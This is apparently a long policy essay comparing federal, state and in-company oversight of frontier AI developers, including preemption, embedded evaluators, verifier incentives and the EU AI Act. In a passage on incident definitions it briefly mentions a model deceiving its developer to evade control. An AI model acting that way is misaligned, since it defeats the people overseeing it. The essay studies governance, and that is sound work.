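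Even those will be hard to interpret, because the same few developers are subject to all three laws. A company that investigates an incident quickly enough for New York will have the same facts ready for California. If an Illinois audit makes a model safer, the model will be safer in every state, so researchers comparing the states would find no difference, however well the audits had worked. They could still compare developers' behaviour before and after a law, or check whether the auditors found problems that the companies had missed, but this would be weaker evidence than a comparison of places with and without the rule.

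### Keeping oversight going

A national regulator can also exist but do very little, as the federal testing centre, CAISI, shows. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. One director was out within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the news agency that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear the White House will soften its findings to please the industry.

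A state attorney general does not work for the president and can enforce state law whatever happens in Washington. This backstop works only if the state has its own law. The original FRONTIER Act would have let state attorneys general enforce the national rules, but if the Under Secretary of Commerce had written weak rules, the states would have had only those to enforce.

States can back up only some of a national body's work. A state can make up for a federal failure to collect incident reports or punish false statements, but it cannot replace tests that rely on classified information about foreign hackers or stop the export of a model. A state official can also decline to enforce a law, for example to keep a large employer happy. Still, where both levels have power to act, oversight lapses only if federal and state officials fail in the same way at the same time.

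### Federal challenges to state laws

The first state AI law that the federal government challenged in court was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, not a frontier safety law. It was the only state AI law that President Trump's December 2025 order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department asked to join a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) describes this as the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law.

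The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent their products from unintentionally affecting people differently by race or sex, but exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the complaint did not mention the law's possible effects on other states. A federal victory would therefore have done little to support the White House's broader claim that AI development crosses state lines too much for states to regulate.

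No court ruled on the question. On May 14 Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on notifying people, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes preemption by the executive branch, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit may have contributed to the change, but it was not the only pressure on Colorado, whose legislators had already postponed the law once in 2025.

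The rest of the federal campaign has also produced little law. The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for publishing a list of "onerous" state laws and had not published one when the Justice Department entered the Colorado case. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. By late November it was still unclear whether any of these efforts would lead to a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

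Companies can also challenge state laws themselves. xAI asked a federal court to suspend a California law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data, and the court refused. xAI appealed, and California has urged the Ninth Circuit to uphold the decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

Political pressure seems to have worked better than litigation, at least in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill much like California's law, which set a 15-day deadline for incident reports and also required companies to publish plans for protecting children. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee unanimously, but died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's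 *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. He also joined 202 other state lawmakers in opposing the three-year freeze in the June federal draft. Illinois passed its law despite the president's opposition to state regulation, so the White House's influence may depend on which party runs a state.

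### Three federal bills with a floor

The three federal proposals of late 2026 all try to combine a national regulator with stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues show that the bills divide the powers differently. Representative Lori Trahan published an outline of the revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. On the same day, three other House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, followed by a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as part of a package, Targeted News Service reported.

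| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over release | Government can block dangerous models | Government must approve each advanced model first | Commerce secretary can block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
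| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The revised FRONTIER Act gives the government the least control over what counts as safe, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It focuses on making companies disclose more. According to Lau and colleagues, it would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. MONITOR would write the informal approval system of summer 2026 into law.

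The SAFE AI Act would give government the most power. Models would have to meet government standards before a company could release them or use them internally. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models harmed third parties through actions that nobody intended. The secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months.

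A floor is especially useful during those 18 months. AVERI had warned that preemption could end state duties before federal ones began, but under a floor the state duties would continue. The floor also helped make the SAFE AI Act bipartisan, or at least did not prevent it. The Act's one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, praised it because it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). However, a floor would not have saved Fiefia's bill, since no federal law was blocking it.

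Trahan's outline is the most explicit about the floor. In it, the federal act would preempt only state laws that are less protective. This test is clear enough for a single number, such as a reporting deadline, but harder to apply to a whole law. Suppose the federal rule gives every frontier developer 15 days to report an incident, and a state gives 72 hours but covers only the five largest companies. The state law is stricter for those five and laxer for all other developers. A court could compare the two laws clause by clause and let the 72-hour deadline stand, or compare them as a whole and find the state law either more or less protective. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* also raises the question of who would decide which laws are "more protective".

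Developers who support state laws do not necessarily support a national minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic endorsed the Illinois law, but its draft of a federal bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

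### What a floor does to the two-region example

The example of two regions that require weeks of testing also shows what a national minimum can achieve. The cautious region would choose 8 weeks for itself and the relaxed region 4. If each week of testing in one region is worth *k* = 2 to the other, the best rules are 10 weeks for the cautious region and 6 for the relaxed one, for a total gain of 68. Separate rules and the best single rule, 8 weeks for both, each give 64.

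Now suppose the national government sets a floor of 6 weeks and lets either region require more. The relaxed region moves up from 4 weeks to 6, and the cautious region stays at 8. Including the benefit to the neighbour, the cautious region's rule is worth (8 + 2) × 8 − 8²/2 = 48, and the relaxed region's is worth (4 + 2) × 6 − 6²/2 = 18. The total is 66, which is 2 short of the best outcome, while the alternatives both fall 4 short. The relaxed region now has the rule a planner would give it, so the remaining loss comes from the cautious region, which still tests for 2 weeks less than would be best for the two regions together.

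| Spillover *k* | Separate rules | One rule | Best floor | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 36 | 40 (4 weeks) | 40 |
| 1 | 52 | 49 | 52.5 (5 weeks) | 53 |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 66 (6 weeks) | 68 |
| 3 | 76 | 81 | 81 (9 weeks) | 85 |

A well-chosen floor is never worse than the best single rule here when *k* is not negative. Once *k* is above about 2.8, the best floor is so high that the cautious region does not want to exceed it, and the floor becomes a single rule. The relaxed region also has reason to prefer a floor to a single rule. At *k* = 2, it gets 24 under separate rules, 22 under the floor and 16 under the single rule.

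A negative *k* reverses the result. If each week of testing harms the other region by 2, the best rules are 6 weeks and 2 weeks. Both regions would choose stricter rules than these on their own, so a floor can't help. A ceiling of 6 weeks would raise the total from 16 to 18, out of a possible 20. The choice between a floor and a ceiling therefore depends on whether a state's caution mostly helps or mostly harms people elsewhere, which the two sides already disagree about.

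A second set of rules also adds to companies' costs. At *k* = 2 the floor is worth 2 more than the single rule, so it is the better choice unless the added cost is more than 2. That cost should be small where one rule is stricter than the other, as with reporting deadlines, but it grows when the rules define things differently. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum found that the June federal draft, unlike the state laws, did not require actual harm for something to count as a critical safety incident. But the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade control, which the state laws included. A company subject to both would have had to assess every incident under two definitions.

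The industry's best-known estimate of these costs comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, which calculated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group, relying on its own assumptions, expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which the group counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, so it doesn't isolate the cost of adding a second frontier safety law to the first. That cost, for a handful of very large companies, could be tiny by comparison.

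### When one state governs everyone

Opponents of a floor object that it lets one large state set the rules for the whole country. About one in nine Americans lives in California, and several of the most important developers are based there. A company that wants to release one model everywhere on the same day must first satisfy the strictest state. In the example, suppose that *k* = 0, so neither region's testing helps the other, but the developer releases the model in both regions only after the longer test. Even with a floor, the relaxed region then waits 8 weeks instead of the 4 it chose, and its gain falls from 8 to 0.

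California's leaders openly want to influence other places. When Newsom signed SB 53, he spoke of the state's role in shaping AI policy "beyond our borders", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise expect the way California carries out the law to matter across the United States and abroad.

Supporters of state power can reply that California influences everyone's AI whether or not it regulates. If California had no frontier law, models made there would still reach Texas, and Texans would have no say in that either. Supporters can also point out that Congress could later replace the national minimum with a ceiling on state rules if California went too far. Representative Ted Lieu of California, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January 2027, has said he would reject a bill that made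 federal standards a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but a future majority might accept one.

The Constitution does not clearly forbid this sort of influence. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to a California law that bans the sale of meat from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork eaten there comes from other states. An AI law that covered training in California would regulate work done in the state itself. The federal government could still argue that an AI law interferes with national security or foreign policy, which would be harder to argue about a pork law.

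The reply works best for existing laws. When SB 53 makes a developer publish its safety framework, people in Texas can read it too, and their access to the model isn't delayed. The objection is much stronger against the powers Newsom's advisers recommended in November. If California could order an emergency shutdown or cap recursive self-improvement, it could take a model away from people in every state or keep it from being built. Under the MONITOR Act, it might be able to do so even after the federal government had approved the model. People who disagreed could vote for a Congress that would overrule California, but they would need a majority in both houses and a president willing to sign the bill.

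## The case for placing oversight in or near the company

Federal and state regulators learn much of what they know about a new model from the company that built it. Some proposals therefore put the first line of oversight inside the company, or with a checker who works closely with it. Their supporters disagree about who should be able to overrule a company and when, though few want companies to have final authority over everything.

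### What a developer knows

Suppose engineers at Larkfield, the invented company from the hospital case, notice during training that a model is getting good at breaking into computer networks. They may know this weeks before Larkfield has anything to report to a regulator, and they can cut off the model's internet access the same afternoon. They also know how much time and money each precaution would take, and whether two weeks of extra testing would catch nearly as much as two months. But Larkfield has a reason to exaggerate the time and money needed when it talks to a regulator.

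Anthropic defends its use of outside evaluators by comparing them to bank examiners, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider does, so regulators station examiners in its offices. The comparison is a good argument for putting a checker inside the company. But unlike Anthropic's evaluators, bank examiners work for the government, which may be one reason the company concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

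Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that research alone could take decades to produce mature methods of managing AI risk. In the meantime, companies can make "if-then commitments", promises to add particular safeguards if a model gains a particular dangerous ability. They can test and revise these as they do their products, whereas a detailed law passed too early might be badly designed and hard to change. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic soon afterwards, admits that early commitments will often be vague and poorly justified. He suggests that critics look instead at how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions they list. But a company may also revise a commitment because it is about to break it, so frequent revision does not necessarily show progress.

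Knowing about a risk also doesn't give a company the right to impose it. Larkfield may be the best judge of how likely its model is to damage a power grid, but the people who would lose their electricity have a claim to decide how large a chance is acceptable. Some developers have consulted the public, and Anthropic once had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, object that the company still decides which questions to ask and which answers to follow in such exercises. They want people outside the company to be able to challenge its decisions, which requires some separation of powers. OpenAI accepts the principle in its blueprint for a federal framework, writing that society should manage frontier risks "through representative government, not by private companies acting alone".

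The company's knowledge is therefore a strong reason to keep oversight close to it when the task is noticing and reacting to dangers, but a weak one when the task is deciding how much danger the public should accept. Four designs try to use this knowledge while giving others different amounts of power over the company.

| | Company alone | Enforced self-regulation | Licensed verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
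|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Company | Company, with government approval | Government sets the goal, verifiers choose the methods | Government |
| Who pays the checker | Usually the company | Company | Company | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy |
| Who sees the model | Staff and invited outsiders | Company's compliance staff, with government inspections | The verifier the company hires | Government staff |
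| Who can stop a release | Company | Company, or government if the company breaks its rules | Verifier, if release requires its certificate | Government |
| If the checker misses a danger | Company decides what to change | Government can punish the company and demand better rules | Verifier can lose its licence | Legislature can hold the agency to account |

### The company's own bodies

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the trustees choose their own successors and elect some of the company's directors, eventually a majority. They can therefore replace the people who supervise the chief executive, but they cannot block a model themselves. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent.

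Decisions about particular models are made below board level. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, which the company has since replaced, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The same two people proposed changes to the policy, according to the text quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Those changes needed the approval of the board, which had to consult the trust, but the trust had no veto.

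OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The foundation's board appoints the committee and can change its members, and most of that board's members also sat on the company's board when OpenAI made the commitments. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do in everyday cases, the chief executive or a deputy decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

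Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability can go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" accepts the case that it is safe. Such bodies include the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. The framework does not specify who appoints or can dismiss the councils' members. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so Alphabet's management and board can presumably do both.

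On paper, OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to stop a release. The White House accord calls for board committees to receive reports from internal and external checkers and make sure the company fixes any problems, but it does not mention a power to stop a release.

On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force and the accord's signatories agreed on its deadlines, CNA reports. Each company is to hire its external auditor by December 31, 2026, but the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to audit against. The companies stressed the need for auditing standards and will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026).

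A company that misses the accord's deadline will have broken its promise but not the law. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it might have more than moral force, because the administration could again use export controls against a developer, as it did against Anthropic in June. In an interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to check and enforce compliance. That arrangement would let the government overrule companies, which the accord itself does not.

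### Outsiders whom the company invites

Companies have also let outsiders test their models, usually on the company's terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that these evaluators often get limited access, information and time. When the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR had run a pilot with several companies earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any of them could have pulled out partway through. The companies could also remove non-public information about themselves from the report.

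Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same.

Six METR employees now have offices, computers and internal access at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the removed information. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical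 and biological weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's terms are stricter. On November 16, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Apollo will work at the company for four months, but OpenAI chooses which employees it may speak to and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One critic complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the staff's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's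 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes, so it seems closer to a consultant than an auditor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but falls short of Altman's promise.

Better access helps evaluators find problems, but it gives them no power to make the company fix what they find. In May, before it moved into Anthropic's offices, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim. Readers could judge the criticism, but Anthropic had no duty to act on it, and would have none if METR reached the same conclusion today from inside the company.

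### Company rules that government enforces

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite describe enforced self-regulation, in which the government requires each company to write rules for itself that fit its own operations. An agency approves the rules or sends them back, and imposes its own if the company will not write good ones. Breaking an approved rule is against the law.

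At Larkfield, this might begin with a rule that the company will not release a model that can break into a hospital's network without human help. The agency finds Larkfield's test too easy and insists on a harder one. Compliance staff paid by Larkfield run the harder test on the new model and advise against releasing it. If the managers overrule them, the head of compliance, unlike the auditor in the hospital case, has a legal duty to tell the agency, which can take Larkfield to court. Because government inspectors mostly check that the compliance staff do their job, they do not have to test every model themselves.

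If the compliance staff wrongly pass a model, Larkfield is still responsible for breaking its own rule. Responsibility is harder to assign when the rules did not cover the danger. Larkfield could say that it followed the rules the agency approved, and the agency would share the blame.

Ayres and Braithwaite knew that, under their proposal, an agency would have to approve a separate set of rules for every company, and companies might write rules that let them evade the spirit of the law. Approving rules should be a small burden in frontier AI because there are so few developers. Evasion is a bigger problem, since an official needs to understand a model nearly as well as its developer does to notice that a test is too easy.

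California's SB 53 makes a developer's own safety framework enforceable but does not require an official to approve it first. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. If approval were required, the state could reject a framework that promised too little.

### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that government set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which, and could switch. Competition is supposed to reward regulators that find better and cheaper ways to reach the government's goal. The government would check the results and revoke the licence of any private regulator that allowed too much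 risk.

Some of the federal bills and California's SB 813 include independent verification organizations, a more modest version of the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose. Under the original FRONTIER Act, for example, these organizations would mainly have checked compliance, whereas Hadfield and Clark's regulators would write more of the rules themselves.

Larkfield would choose a verifier, pay its fee and give it access to the model. If the law made a certificate a condition of release, the verifier could stop the release by refusing one. Otherwise it could only report its findings, and Larkfield or the government would decide. A verifier that passed a dangerous model could lose its licence. If it failed a safe one, Larkfield could switch to another verifier. Being able to switch protects developers from incompetent verifiers, but it also lets them shop around for a lenient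 one.

An auditor hired under the White House accord has no licence that could be revoked if it misses a danger. The company may decide not to hire it again, but a company that wanted a lenient auditor might be satisfied.

### Government evaluators inside the company

A government can also send its own staff, as the SAFE AI Act would. There are precedents in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and the regulator of American national banks pays its examiners largely with fees from the banks, which cannot stop paying because they dislike an examiner's findings.

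At Larkfield, government evaluators would watch the model during training, read the test results and talk to the engineers. If they noticed the model's hacking skill, they would tell their agency, which could halt the release under standards the government had written. Larkfield could challenge the order in court. If the evaluators missed the danger, the hospital would probably struggle to sue them. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), a case about federal supervision of a failing savings institution, the Supreme Court ruled that people cannot sue the federal government over officials' policy judgements. Congress could still question the agency's leaders, cut its budget or change its powers.

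The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier labs to assess. It also points out a weakness in OpenAI's proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline.

CAISI has far less money for this work than the companies do. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each. Accenture's share alone is at least 20 times CAISI's yearly budget of $10 million. A government that wanted its own people inside every frontier developer would have to spend far more than the United States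 does now, or charge the developers for it.

### When a company chooses and pays its checker

A verifier that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. Stan Ventures reports that, as of November 2025, OpenAI paid assessors in money or cheap computing power, but never based payment on whether their findings were favourable. This removes the crudest form of pressure, but an assessor can still worry about whether the company will hire it again.

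A simple calculation shows when the threat of losing a licence is enough to keep a verifier honest. Suppose that a verifier has *n* clients, each worth *F* in future profit, and finds a serious fault in Larkfield's model. If it reports the fault, Larkfield will switch to another verifier with probability *q*, so honesty costs it *qF* on average. If it keeps quiet, someone will find out with probability *p*. The government will then withdraw its licence and it will lose all its clients, so silence costs it *pnF* on average. A verifier that cares only about money will report the fault if *pn* is greater than *q*.

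If *q* is 50 percent and *p* is 5 percent, the verifier needs more than 10 clients before it gains from being honest. With only about five frontier labs, even a verifier that worked for all of them would keep quiet. The numbers are invented, but they show why a system that works for ordinary accountants, who have many clients, might fail in a market with only a few buyers.

The simplest remedy is for the government to assign verifiers to developers. Larkfield then cannot switch, so *q* is zero, and the verifier has a reason to report the fault if there is even a small chance of losing its licence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes a test of a version of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some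 factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much assignment alone would achieve.

Assigning verifiers to companies also has drawbacks. It removes much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark hoped would improve the tests, and it gives officials a new way to favour or punish a company. A president in a dispute with a developer could assign it the most hostile verifier.

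Repeating some of the tests would raise *p*, the chance of discovering a false report. With five clients, *p* would have to exceed 10 percent in the example, so the government would need enough skilled staff to catch more than one false pass in ten. This is much cheaper than testing every model, but it still requires a competent public body.

Liability would make a verifier pay damages as well as lose its licence. If each of the five clients is worth $20 million, honesty would be the more profitable choice only if the damages exceeded $100 million. A small verifier would go bankrupt before paying that much, so the threat would work only if the law required it to have insurance. The insurer would then have its own reason to check the verifier's work. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Miles Brundage, who founded the auditing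 institute AVERI after leaving OpenAI, thinks insurers might demand audits of developers even without a law. An insurer has more reason than the developer to want an honest audit, because it loses money if the audit is wrong.

These remedies target verifiers who hide what they know, and they do less about honest mistakes. Evaluators can often learn little from test results about how a model will behave in other settings, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If courts punished every mistake, verifiers might reject safe models to protect themselves, or leave the business. A fairer rule would punish a verifier for hiding a result or skipping a test, but that requires an agreed standard of good testing, which does not exist yet.

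An evaluator can also depend on a company in ways that a rule about audit fees would not cover. Accenture has had a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding to paying Accenture directly. But even a nonprofit that takes no money from a developer needs the developer's permission to enter the building and see the models. Pooled funding would not change that, so an evaluator that expects to publish unfavorable findings also needs a legal right of access that the company cannot withdraw.

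## The case for giving each level different powers

Only a public authority can create a legal right of access, but the evaluator who uses it need not work for the government. Supporters of giving each level different powers generalize from cases like this, arguing that a body good at one part of oversight may be bad at another, so each power should go to the level best able to use it. The levels then need some way to stop one another from taking extra powers or neglecting their own.

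### Deciding where a power belongs

Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher level should act only when lower levels cannot do the job well enough. In a classic statement of it in 1931, Pope Pius XI warned the state against taking over what smaller associations could do. The EU later wrote a version into its treaties. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, when the EU shares a power with its member states, it may act only if the states cannot sufficiently achieve the goal and the EU can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. If national parliaments with a third of the votes object to a proposal on this ground, the Commission must reconsider it but can still go ahead if it gives reasons.

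A French inspector can visit a hospital in Lyon and check whether the staff use a diagnostic tool properly, so under subsidiarity that task stays with France. If the 27 member states each tested the general-purpose model behind the tool, they would repeat one another's work, and few could hire the people to do it. Subsidiarity therefore favours testing the model at EU level. But the principle has no threshold for how badly the lower level must do before the higher one steps in, so two people can accept it and still disagree about who should hold a particular power.

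The political economist Elinor Ostrom came to similar conclusions from fieldwork. She studied polycentric governance, in which many decision-making bodies are formally independent but take one another into account. In the 1970s, when reformers wanted to merge small American police departments into large ones, she and her colleagues compared how cities organized their policing. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), reports that metropolitan areas were most efficient when many departments did the patrolling but only a few bodies ran services such as radio communications and crime laboratories.

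Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* applies Ostrom's later research on shared fisheries, forests and irrigation to AI. Farmers in eastern Spain have shared water for nearly a thousand years. Each canal has a local association, whose members watch one another as they irrigate. A court in Valencia, which has met every Thursday for at least five centuries, settles disputes between the associations. Ostrom called such layers "nested enterprises". The institute argues that oncologists learn how AI performs in cancer care by using it, so their professional bodies should govern its use there. States, alone or together, would handle matters such as the security of frontier models and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

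The comparison with irrigation works better for hospitals than for AI laboratories. A farmer who takes too much water harms neighbours, but they can see the canal and the farmer will need their help next season. Most people whom a frontier model could harm cannot see it during training and have no dealings with its developer. The Cosmos Institute accepts that a few laboratories would still control the most powerful models, however many nested enterprises there were. Professional bodies also have their own interests. For example, radiologists who decide whether AI may read scans are partly deciding about their own jobs.

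### Keeping each level to its task

In *The Robust Federation* (2009), the political scientist Jenna Bednar examines why governments in a federation respect the division of powers. She describes three ways of violating it. A national government can encroach on the regions' powers, and a region can shirk its share of a common task or shift burdens onto its neighbours. All three are tempting because the government responsible keeps the gain and bears only part of the loss.

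The other governments can retaliate, but a region that withholds taxes or threatens to secede also hurts itself, so the threat is believable only against serious violations. Bednar therefore looks at four safeguards that can work earlier. Structural safeguards give regions a place in national institutions, such as an upper house. Political safeguards work through parties, because national politicians who need regional colleagues to win elections have a reason to respect them. Popular safeguards rely on voters to punish a government that oversteps, and judicial safeguards rely on courts.

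None of these safeguards is reliable alone. Courts can deal with small violations but depend on others to enforce their rulings. Voters have great power, but they rarely notice small violations. Bednar argues that the safeguards have to work as a set, with mild penalties for minor violations, severe ones for major violations, and enough overlap that the system still works if one fails.

Recent American events fit this account only partly. Senators struck out the ban on state AI laws, as a structural safeguard should lead them to do. In Utah, however, party ties helped the White House stop a state bill, while Bednar expects such ties to protect the regions. Her theory is also about governments, and at most some of the safeguards carry over to companies, since a developer has no voters and no seat in an upper house.

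### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act divides tasks among levels more deliberately than American law does. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Developers assess the risks of their own models.

Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Their developers must test them, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Developers that sign it write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and send the AI Office a report on each model. Some developers have refused to sign, but Article 55 still applies to them. Until July 2026, the Commission could approve such a code through a legal act that gave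 the code general validity across the EU.

That change was part of a package of amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which mostly added to the AI Office's responsibilities. The AI Office now has exclusive authority over an AI system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, as with a developer's own chatbot. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

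National authorities continue to supervise the developer's systems in some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, the courts, and regulated products such as medical devices. They also supervise systems provided by police forces, border agencies and, in some cases, banks. A business that uses a developer's chatbot remains under national supervision unless it belongs to the same corporate group as the developer.

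The amendments describe in detail how the two levels must work together on the systems that the AI Office supervises:

| Situation | What the AI Office must do | What national bodies must do |
|---|---|---|
| A national authority suspects a violation | Reply within four months that it will act, or explain why not | Send a reasoned request and help with the case |
| The AI Office inspects a company's premises | Tell the authority where the company or its representative is based | Call the police if the company obstructs the inspection |
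| The inspection needs a judge's permission | Apply to a national judge | Check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive |
| The AI Office plans to take a system off a national market | Notify that country's authority first | No power to veto |

A national judge may not question whether an inspection is necessary, and only the EU's courts can rule on whether the AI Office acted lawfully. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies.

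The EU divides privacy enforcement differently. National authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation and, as Marcelin explains, must cooperate through a "one-stop shop" in cross-border cases. The authority where a company has its main European base takes the lead, which for many American technology firms means Ireland. Critics have long complained that this leaves a small country to police some of its largest employers. The AI Act avoids that problem for general-purpose models by having the Commission enforce the rules.

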